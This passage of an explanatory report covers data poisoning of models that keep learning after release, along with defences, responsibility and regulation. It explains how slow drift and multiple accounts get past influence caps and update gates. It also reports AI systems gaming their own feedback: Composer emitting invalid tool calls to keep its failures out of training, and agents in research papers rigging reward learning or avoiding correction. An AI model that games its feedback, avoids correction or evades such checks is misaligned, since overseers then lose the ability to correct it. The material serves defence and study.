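A service might also limit each person's total influence, for example by accepting at most ten inputs from each account between reviews. With c = 0.01, one account can then move a parameter by at most 0.1. But someone with 20 accounts can still move it by 2, as far as a single account could with 200 inputs and no limit. If the service halved the limit, the attacker could still move the parameter by 2 with 40 accounts.

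The limit works only if accounts are hard to obtain. If each account costs £5, an attacker can buy the 20 needed for a displacement of 2 for £100. The operator could make accounts harder to obtain by requiring a subscription or proof of identity, but this would exclude some honest users, especially those who need to remain anonymous.

A system can also cap the combined influence of all new accounts. If accounts less than a month old can together move the parameter by at most 0.2, opening 2,000 of them moves it no further than opening two. Honest newcomers then share that allowance with the attacker, and an attacker can open accounts early and wait for them to age past the limit. Neither kind of limit stops a large group of real people who each stay within the rules.

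### Guarantees against attackers who adapt

The bound kc grows with every hostile input because it leaves out the honest inputs that pull the model back. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculate a limit that includes the effect of honest inputs. Their attacker can observe the model's whole history and choose each poisoned input in response. Earlier guarantees covered only attackers who had to poison a data set before training began.

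The result, called a certificate, is an upper limit on the average harm such an attacker can cause over a long run. It assumes that each input has the same probability ε of coming from the attacker, that hostile inputs stay within a fixed range, and that the statistical pattern of honest data doesn't change.

A version of the one-number detector illustrates the method. Its centre m still moves a fraction η of the way towards each input, but the accepted range is now fixed. Honest inputs sit at 0, while the attacker can choose any value from −1 to 1 and wants to keep m as far from 0 as possible. Give each position of the centre a score of |m|/η. After one update, the expected distance from 0 is at most (1 − η)|m| + ηε, so

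expected change in score ≤ ε − |m|

The current distance plus the expected change in score therefore never exceeds ε, whatever the attacker does. Over a long run, the changes in score average out to zero because m can't leave the range from −1 to 1, so the average distance can't exceed ε. If 5% of inputs are hostile, the centre is on average no more than 0.05 from where it should be.

Bose and colleagues prove that any scoring function gives a valid limit, then search among quadratic functions for the one that gives the lowest limit. The range must be fixed, because the original detector's moving range could allow unlimited drift.

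The certificate limits only an average over time, so it doesn't rule out serious harm for short periods. It also assumes that the probability of a hostile input is constant, so it doesn't cover an attacker who sends a burst of inputs at a chosen moment.

Bose and colleagues derived certificates for a learner that estimates an average and for linear classifiers that sort inputs into two classes. They also applied the classifier method to a simple reward model that rates chatbot answers for qualities such as helpfulness. The classifiers and the reward model learned from about 30 features extracted by a larger network that did not change. They left deep networks that learn from human feedback to future work.

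On image classification tasks, such as telling handwritten ones from sevens, they calculated limits on the harm for poisoning rates of 1% to 5%. They then tried three kinds of attack, and the harm always stayed below the certified limit. These results are consistent with the proof but don't show how tight the limit is, because a better attack might do more harm.

The limit applies to hinge loss, a measure of error that is at least 1 for every wrong answer. A certified limit of 0.2 would therefore guarantee an average error rate of at most 20%, but a limit above 1 would not restrict the error rate.

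An operator can also use certificates to choose the learning rate and other settings, by minimising

ordinary loss + κ × certified limit

A larger κ puts more weight on protection against attacks and less on accuracy without them. Because the operator doesn't know the future data, Bose and colleagues chose the settings on related tasks, such as telling fours from nines, before testing them on ones and sevens.

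### Checking an update before release

An update gate tests the changed model, so it can catch damage without identifying the inputs that caused it. According to NIST, attacks that make a model worse at everything usually show up in ordinary measures such as accuracy. Targeted attacks are much harder to detect because they change few answers.

Suppose a gate uses 1,000 questions drawn at random from ordinary requests, and an attacker has changed the model's answers on a subject that comes up once in 10,000 requests. The chance that the test includes even one question on that subject is

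1 − 0.9999^1000 ≈ 9.5%

Even then, one wrong answer lowers the score by only 0.1 percentage points. The operator could add more questions on the subject, but only after identifying it as a possible target. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o after launch evaluations that did not measure sycophancy.

Slow drift can also pass a gate that compares each version only with the one before. If the operator accepts a loss of up to half a percentage point per update, 20 updates can lower accuracy by ten points without failing a check. With one update every five hours, this would take about four days.

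The operator has to accept some apparent drops in test scores because the scores vary by chance. For a model that answers 80% of questions correctly, the standard error on a random sample of 1,000 questions is about 1.3 points. Reducing that error to a quarter of a point would take 25,600 questions.

The operator could also compare each update with a fixed older version, which would catch losses that accumulate over many updates. But legitimate learning also moves the model away from that version, so the operator eventually has to choose a new reference, which will include any drift that nobody has noticed by then.

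### Checking how the model moves

Hu and Duan propose a gate that checks changes in the model's parameters instead of its answers. A large change alone does not identify an attack, because legitimate data also cause large changes when they repair earlier damage.

Take a one-number model that moves halfway towards the value each new data set favours. Honest data favour 0, but one poisoned data set favours 10 and moves the model from 0 to 5. The next two honest data sets bring it back to 2.5 and then 1.25. The operator can calculate how far apart the values favoured by two successive data sets are:

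difference = (latest movement − 0.5 × previous movement) / 0.5

For the poisoned data set and the honest one after it, the score is (−2.5 − 2.5)/0.5 = −10. For the two honest ones, it is (−1.25 + 1.25)/0.5 = 0, even though the model is still recovering. Hu and Duan's gate calculates a similar score for models with many parameters and raises an alarm when the score is far above its recent average. The score can't be used to identify which of the two data sets is poisoned, so the system discards both updates and returns to the version before them.

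In each of two image experiments, the researchers poisoned ten randomly chosen data sets out of 100, and the gate detected every attack. In one experiment, the model's accuracy stayed "deceptively stable" under attack, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would probably have missed the attacks.

The protection also makes the model learn less from honest data. If no two poisoned data sets are close together, discarding ten of them also discards ten of the 90 honest ones. The exact method has to store about 3p² numbers for a model with p parameters, or three trillion for a million parameters, though approximations can reduce this greatly.

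Hu and Duan prove that when an attacker changes only the labels used to train a linear model, the error shrinks at least in proportion to K²/T, where K is the number of poisoned data sets and T is the total number. If K stays at ten while T grows from 100 to 10,000, K²/T falls from 1 to 0.01. If a tenth of all data sets are poisoned, K²/T rises from 1 to 100 over the same range, and the proof no longer guarantees that the error shrinks.

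Slow drift can defeat this gate too. If honest data sets normally differ by about 0.1, an attacker can raise the favoured value by 0.1 each time without standing out. After 100 data sets, the value will have risen by 10.

### Restoring an earlier version

Restoring a saved version of the model can undo damage that every other defence missed, if someone notices the damage and has a clean copy. An operator who keeps only the last seven daily copies and discovers an attack ten days after it began has no clean copy left. Restoring an older copy would remove the damage, but it would also erase everything the model had learned from honest users since that copy was saved.

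If the operator has kept the inputs, it can recover some of this learning by retraining on all but the suspicious ones. But storing people's messages and pictures for longer puts their privacy at greater risk. The operator also has to change the update rule or block the attacker, since the same inputs could otherwise do the same damage again. Restoring the model can't undo effects outside it, such as insecure code that a programmer has already copied from a coding assistant.

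Regular resets don't depend on anyone noticing an attack. If a model is reset after every 200 inputs, changes from at most 200 inputs can build up, but each reset also erases useful changes.

### Official guidance

NIST describes its taxonomy of attacks and defences as voluntary guidance. It suggests defending against targeted poisoning by controlling access to training data, checking the data and recording where it came from. Access controls suit a company's private data set better than a public service, which cannot learn from outsiders if it excludes them.

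In March 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation turned to monitoring AI systems after release. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers and concluded that best practices were still "nascent". The problems they list include detecting drift and capturing feedback loops between people and AI systems. How often to monitor a system and how far to rely on automated checks remain open questions. Rao and colleagues do not set rules for solving these problems, and they report that practitioners repeatedly asked for more guidance.

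### Which defences suit which route

In online learning, updates often happen too quickly for a person to review, so the most useful defences are a fixed range of acceptable inputs and a cap on each update. An operator can also restore the model automatically, as Kloft and Laskov did when their detector raised too many false alarms. Keeping updates on one device, as Face ID does, also helps.

In test-time adaptation (TTA), the operator has no current labels for a gate to use. Labelled pictures from before release may be misleading, because adapting to snow can make a classifier worse on sunny pictures even without an attack. Robust statistics, regular resets and separate batches for different customers suit TTA better than a gate does.

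For test-time training (TTT), the simplest protection is to discard the new weights after each request. If the operator keeps them, each update needs to first pass tests of the model's refusals as well as its ability, because training on even ordinary instructions can weaken refusals.

Feedback training leaves the most time for checks, so an operator can use all four kinds of defence. Per-account limits and filters like the one Meta's researchers built against trolls can reduce the influence of hostile ratings. When honest ratings reward flattery, the operator instead needs to give all ratings less weight and use a broader gate.

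## Who initiates a change that an outside input triggers

A cap or a gate can limit what an outsider's input does to a model, but it doesn't settle who made the change. In the drifting detector example, the attacker never touches the centre directly, which is moved by a formula the operator may have written years earlier. This matters because a safety rule may forbid a system from changing itself without approval, and European law treats a learned change differently if the provider determined it in advance.

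The same question arises when a thief uses a stolen bank card. The thief enters the correct PIN, and the bank's computer pays out under a rule the bank wrote. Most people would say the thief initiated the payment, even if the bank has to cover the loss, so the party that initiates a change may not be the one responsible for it.

### Five acts

An automatic update involves five acts, which different parties may perform:

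1. Someone writes the update rule.
2. Someone switches it on.
3. Someone supplies the input.
4. A computer calculates the update.
5. Someone accepts the result, or the system applies it without asking.

With the test-time adaptation method TENT, researchers wrote the rule, a company may switch it on, and the company's customers supply the pictures. The company's server calculates new values of γ and β and uses them for the next batch without anyone accepting or rejecting them. With GPT-4o, users supplied the ratings and OpenAI did everything else, including deciding to release the result.

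When nobody accepts individual results, the operator's decision to switch on the rule has to count as acceptance. The operator then gives a standing authorization, approving the rule before anyone knows which inputs will drive it.

### The case for each party

The operator has a strong claim to be the initiator because nothing would change without its standing authorization. Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, apply this reasoning to Tay. They argue that software that learns from the public always has the kind of weakness Tay's users exploited, so its developers should expect surprises. They write that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse" for whoever releases it.

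They also think Microsoft could have kept the abuse from the public if people had monitored Tay during its first day. Reviewers would have had to check each tweet before it appeared. Tay posted about 100 tweets a minute, so if each check took five seconds, Microsoft would have needed nine reviewers at a time, which it could have afforded.

Bryson (2016), in *Bot authoring is not tool building*, agrees that Microsoft should have known better but credits the company with taking responsibility for its mistake. She contrasts Microsoft with Tony Veale, a maker of Twitter bots, who insisted that anyone who held him responsible for his bots did not understand agency.

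The person who supplies an input has the better claim to having initiated a change if they chose the input to produce that change. In Zhang and colleagues' control experiments, the attacker chose where the model should end up, then worked out which inputs would get it there, using the update rule as a tool. Someone who asks a chatbot an ordinary question may also change the model, but without intending to.

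The system itself may initiate a change when its outputs shape the inputs that later change it. For example, Cursor's Composer produced invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept those failures out of its training data. *Tay is you* (Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé, 2019) argues that responsibility requires agency and rationality, so people can't assign it directly to bots. But a falling rock can start an avalanche without being responsible for it, so this argument doesn't rule out a system initiating a change.

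In *Talking to Bots*, Neff and Nagy (2016) reject the search for a single initiator. They use the term "symbiotic agency" for action that people and a technology produce together, each depending on the other. Their main evidence is that Microsoft based Tay on the technology of its Chinese chatbot Xiaoice, which by all accounts stayed sociable. If similar code gave such different results, the code alone can't explain what happened to Tay. However, the two chatbots differed in language, platform and how publicly they talked, so the comparison doesn't show how much Tay's users contributed.

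Neff and Nagy also analysed 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user. Some people described Tay as a victim of human nastiness, and others as a sign that technology was out of control. The tweets are evidence of how people assign blame, but not of what changed Tay, which Neff and Nagy did not set out to explain.

Saying that everyone involved initiated the change together suits gradual drift better than sabotage. In the business plan example, thousands of honest ratings made a chatbot flattering, and no single rating made a noticeable difference. Miller and colleagues also favour shared responsibility, at least among the developers, the software and the people who train it. But an operator can't work out from this answer whom to block, or a regulator whom to order to fix the system.

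### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that sometimes nobody can justly be held responsible for what a learning machine does. He reasons that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manual determines who has control. An operator who uses the machine as the manual describes accepts responsibility for the results, but the manufacturer is responsible if the machine doesn't behave as described.

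A machine that learns in use upsets this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its parameters since it left the factory. Even a proof that the lift will eventually reach the shortest overall waiting time would not rule out such failures, because the lift learns by trial and error and has to make mistakes on the way. Matthias argues that as the programmer's control shrinks, the influence of the machine's surroundings grows.

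Matthias and Miller's group disagree about what a manufacturer has to foresee. Matthias asks whether it could have predicted the particular failure that occurred, while Miller's group asks only whether it could have predicted failures of some kind, as a maker of learning lifts clearly could. In a footnote, Matthias partly concedes the point, allowing that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without proper warnings.

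A manufacturer can also control an outcome without predicting it. Suppose the lift's software sends the nearest free car to anyone who has waited five minutes, regardless of its learned parameters. Half-hour waits become very unlikely, even though nobody can predict individual journeys any better. If the manufacturer could easily have added this limit, it had more control than Matthias's argument implies.

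Matthias also claims that society can't do without learning machines, because simpler programs can't handle the complex tasks they do. His claim is more convincing for planetary exploration, one of his examples, than for a product that could work without learning from its users. Cursor, for instance, could have given up the modest gains from retraining Composer on its users' reactions.

In Matthias's examples, office traffic or the surface of Mars shapes the machine, and neither has intentions. An attacker who supplies the inputs, however, knows the facts and chooses to act, and so meets Matthias's conditions for responsibility. The responsibility gap is wider when honest people's reactions change a model in a way that none of them intended.

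### Four tests

One can compare the parties that may have initiated the change by asking, for each one, whether the change would have happened without it, whether it could choose the end state, whether it foresaw the change, and whether it had permission for what it did.

The first test gives sensible answers for a crowd only if the crowd is treated as one party. Suppose 60 people take turns sending the drifting detector the largest value it accepts, with no honest traffic in between. Together they move the centre to 3, which is just enough for the detector to accept a request of 4. If any one of them had stayed away, the centre would have stopped at 2.95 and the request would have failed, so all 60 pass the test. But if 61 people take part, the request would succeed without any one of them, so nobody passes.

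The ability to choose an end state comes in degrees. An attacker who supplies a tenth of the detector's traffic can hold the centre, on average, anywhere between about −0.11 and 0.11. The operator determines the width of this interval by setting the accepted range r, so it chooses the set of possible results from which the attacker picks one.

The table applies the tests to five cases. For Tay, it assumes that the chatbot did learn from abusive users, which nobody has proved.

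| Case | The change required | Who could choose the end state? | Who foresaw the change? | Who had permission? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay | Microsoft, and the abusive users as a group | The users, roughly | Perhaps some users; Microsoft expected misuse, but not this kind | Microsoft; users could chat, but not for this purpose |
| Poisoned test batch | The operator and the attacker | The attacker | The attacker | The operator; the attacker could submit pictures, but not to spoil other people's results |
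| Selective ratings | The provider, the attacker, and a model that sometimes gives the false answer | The attacker, among answers the model already gives | The attacker, without certainty | The provider; the attacker could rate answers, but not dishonestly |
| GPT-4o update | OpenAI, and the users as a group | OpenAI | Nobody, as far as is known | OpenAI and the users |
| Model trained on a user's own prompt | The operator and the user | The operator, in part | Often nobody | The operator; the user could ask questions, but may not know that they train the model |

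The tests conflict most in cases of poisoning, where the attacker chose and foresaw the result but only the operator had permission to change the model. In the GPT-4o case, OpenAI passes every test except foresight, which nobody passes. A person who types an ordinary prompt passes the first test but almost none of the others.

The second test seems the best guide when somebody deliberately aimed at the result. By that standard, the attackers initiated the changes that the poisoned batch and the selective ratings triggered. If nobody aimed at the result, the operator is the better choice of initiator, because it switched on the rule and was best placed to stop it. OpenAI therefore initiated the change in GPT-4o, and an operator that trains on ordinary prompts initiates any change that results. Tay's users initiated a change only if Tay learned from them.

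Someone can initiate a change without doing anything wrong. Customers who coordinate their ratings to make a chatbot less flattering initiate the change, just as a saboteur would. An operator that left an obvious weakness unfixed may share responsibility for a change that an attacker initiated.

### When a learner can choose what it learns

Almost every deployed model affects its future inputs a little, so saying that a system initiated its own change requires a more exact test. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) provides one for an agent, a system that chooses actions to earn reward. The agent in the paper has to learn what it should be rewarded for while it is already trying to maximise the reward.

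They illustrate the problem with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. A career in banking is worth 10 to a child who has learned to value banking, while one in medicine is worth only 1 to a child who has learned to value medicine, because medicine is harder to succeed in. The table shows how the child's choice of parent affects what the child learns.

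| What the parents would answer | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Type of learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same career, with even odds for each | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | 50% | 50% | Unriggable, but influenceable |
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

Learning is uninfluenceable if the right answer is a fact about the world that the agent can discover but can't affect. When the parents agree, the child gets the same answer from either. Learning is riggable if the agent can change, on average, what it will learn. In the last row, the child learns nothing by asking, because choosing which parent to ask amounts to choosing a career.

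The middle row meets a weaker condition. The child can't shift the odds, but when the parents disagree, the choice of parent still decides the answer. Armstrong and colleagues use a chess example to show why this can be harmful. A coin toss decides which side an agent will play, and the agent is supposed to be rewarded if that side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards. The chance that it is rewarded for a white win is 50% whether or not it swaps, so the process is unriggable. But after a swap, the agent earns its reward by losing, which is much easier.

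A riggable process can make an agent accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose that the mother always answers "banker", the father always answers "doctor", and asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 whichever career is right. Asking her is then worse by either standard, but the agent still does it because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 after asking her and only 1 after asking the father.

An agent may also avoid learning altogether. In one simulation, both parents would have answered "doctor", but the agent asked neither and stayed evenly divided between the two careers. It calculated that going straight for the banker's money was worth 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1 for the step), while asking would have left it with less than 1. It scored −0.1 by the correct standard. Composer's invalid tool calls had a similar effect, because they prevented feedback that would have lowered its score.

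The definitions also apply to outsiders if we substitute their inputs for the agent's actions. An attacker who can hold the detector's centre at either 0.11 or −0.11 can rig it, and the distance between the two values measures the extent of the rigging. Nearly every system that learns from unverified inputs is riggable in this sense. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable too. So an operator who wants to be able to correct a system can't simply require that nobody be able to influence what it learns.

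They illustrate a partial solution with an envelope. If an agent has to maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour, it can write the note itself. If it has to maximise the reward that someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, forging the note achieves nothing. A chatbot's developer could approximate this by using ratings from people who have talked only to an older, frozen version. The new model couldn't have influenced those ratings, but a hostile user still could.

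### Tampering with feedback

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, study agents that can interfere with the feedback meant to correct them. In their example, an agent pushes objects into a goal area and receives

reward = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so a should be 1 and b should be −1. By mistake, the agent starts with a = −1 and b = 1. Passing the user corrects both numbers. The agent can also flip the sign of either number on its own by standing on a particular square.

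Suppose there are one diamond and two rocks, and only the final arrangement counts:

| What the agent does | Reward it receives | Reward by the user's standard |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the user and collects the diamond | 1 | 1 |
| Avoids the user and collects the rocks | 2 | −2 |
| Sets both numbers to 1 and collects everything | 3 | −1 |

An agent that simply maximises the reward it receives will choose the last option. Everitt and colleagues compare several designs that remove this incentive.

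In one design, the agent judges every plan by its current reward formula, so it gains nothing just by changing the formula. If the agent also accounts for how a corrected formula would change its later actions, it avoids the user and collects rocks, because correction would stop it from collecting them. If it instead plans as though its current formula will always apply, it has no reason to avoid the user, and in this example it ends up collecting diamonds.

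An agent that ignores future changes has no incentive to resist the user or anybody else, so an outsider who can reach the numbers can change them as easily as the user can. Everitt and colleagues note that the choice between the two versions depends on whether protecting the formula from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

Another design treats the user's feedback as evidence about what the user wants. In the example, an agent with this design visits the user as soon as possible if it knows that the user's corrections are reliable, and it doesn't learn from a source that it knows to be unreliable. This protects against both outsiders and the agent itself. But the designer has to specify in advance how reliable each source is, and if they get this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction.

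These results assume, among other things, that the reward formula directly affects only the agent. They also cover only incentives, so an agent with no incentive to tamper with its feedback could still do so by accident.

### What an operator approves

Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction from its operators. A strict rule that corrigible systems must not modify themselves without their operators' approval may seem natural, but it would forbid all online learning, because updates take effect before anyone has reviewed them. The ban would cover even a spam filter that learns to flag one new word.

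The obvious way out is to let the operator approve the update rule instead of each update. But if approval of the rule counts as approval of every result, the safeguard loses most of its value:

1. The operator approves a rule that turns any input into some result.
2. The operator has therefore approved every result that the rule can produce.
3. An outsider chooses the input.
4. The outsider therefore chooses which approved result takes effect, and it may be one that the operator would have rejected.

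The second step is the weak one. Someone who signs a blank cheque permits a payment, but hardly agrees to every amount the recipient might write on it. Approval limits an outsider only if it also limits the results, which an operator can arrange in several ways.

The most direct way for people to initiate these changes is to approve each update. This is realistic for Composer, which goes through about five updates a day, but not for a classifier that adapts to one batch of pictures every second, which would need 86,400 approvals a day. Approval also achieves little if the reviewer can't see what has changed, as when OpenAI approved the flattering version of GPT-4o.

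An operator can instead approve a bounded range of outcomes. Any update may then take effect, whoever supplied the input, as long as the model stays within that range. The influence cap is one way to enforce this. The range has to be fixed, because if it moved with the model, the model could drift without limit, as with the drifting detector.

The range should describe behaviour as well as parameters. Margiotta and colleagues' idealised classifier failed completely once its displacement passed 0.5. A displacement limit of 0.6 would have allowed that failure, but requiring at least 95% accuracy on a fixed test would have ruled it out.

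The third option is to let the system learn only from people or devices that the operator trusts. Face ID's passcode requirement works similarly. But trusted people can pass on hostile material without knowing it. For example, an employee might paste a customer's poisoned text into an assistant that learns only from employees.

| What the operator approves | What an outsider can still do | Main cost |
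|---|---|---|
| Each update | Cause damage that the reviewer doesn't notice | Reviewers' time, and slower learning |
| A bounded range of outcomes | Choose any result within the range | Honest learning also stops at the boundary |
| Trusted sources | Steal a trusted account, or get material to a trusted person | The system can't learn from everyone else |

An operator could combine these options by letting anyone's input change the model within a fixed range and accepting changes to the range only from a few named employees. A workable version of the corrigibility rule would let a system change itself within limits its operators have approved, and require new approval for anything outside them. It would always require approval for changes to the update rule, the limits or the list of approvers. Otherwise, a system or an outsider could use one permitted update to loosen the limits on the next.

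### Learned changes under the EU AI Act

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires providers of high-risk systems, such as tools for choosing job applicants, to show that the systems comply with the Act before selling them or putting them into use. Providers must repeat this check, called a conformity assessment, after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines that as a later change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

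Under Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act, changes to a system that keeps learning, and to its performance, are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance, at the first assessment, and described them in the technical documentation. The Act's *Recital 128* (2024), which explains this exception, adds that the assessment must have covered the changes.

The Act doesn't specify whether a provider must determine the update rule or its results in advance. Suppose a recruitment tool learns from recruiters' choices. Its documentation describes the update rule and states that accuracy for any group of applicants will stay within two percentage points of the assessed figure. Some users then manipulate the tool, and its accuracy for older applicants falls by six points. If describing the rule is enough, the provider determined this change in advance and needs no new assessment.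 If the provider had to determine the results, the change falls outside the exception.

The second reading fits the text better, because Article 43(4) refers to changes in the system's performance as well as in the system itself. Under that reading, the exception would allow only a bounded range of changes, while the first reading would allow almost any change.

These rules are hard to apply to outsiders. Under Article 25, a third party that makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. This makes sense for a company that adapts a product and resells it. Taken literally, it could also make a saboteur responsible for the system's next conformity assessment, which the legislators are very unlikely to have intended.

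Article 15 deals with outside influence more directly. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning must remove or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. High-risk systems must also withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance, and their defences must cover data poisoning where appropriate.

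A customer who rates answers dishonestly is a difficult case for this wording. The customer may use the rating button, but not to sabotage the model. The duty covers this customer if "unauthorised" describes actions, but perhaps not if it describes people. The duty on feedback loops doesn't depend on anyone's permission, so it could also apply to drift that honest users cause.

Providers do not have to meet these requirements yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The first applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, including recruitment, and the second to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. A general chatbot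 like Tay would usually fall outside these rules.

### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes to medical software in advance. Congress gave it explicit power to do so in December 2022, and the agency published final guidance for AI software two years later. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell a device. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it covers without submitting a new application for each one.

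According to the guidance, a plan should have three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and deliver the update. The third assesses the benefits and risks of the changes. A plan can cover both updates the software makes automatically and those people install.

For example, a plan for software that detects skin cancer might allow retraining on pictures from new clinics, provided that the software still finds at least 92% of the cancers in a fixed set of test pictures. If poisoned pictures reduced this figure to 80%, the plan would not cover the update. The manufacturer's approval would be narrower than approval for the retraining method alone, because the results would also have to meet a standard.

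The two systems differ in who checks the limits. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's plan before authorizing it. Under the EU Act, providers of many high-risk systems, including recruitment tools, do their own conformity assessments, so a provider may be the only party that examines its description of future changes. Outside review makes it harder for a provider to approve too wide a range, but a poisoned update could still meet the overall standard if it made the skin cancer software miss only one rare type of cancer.
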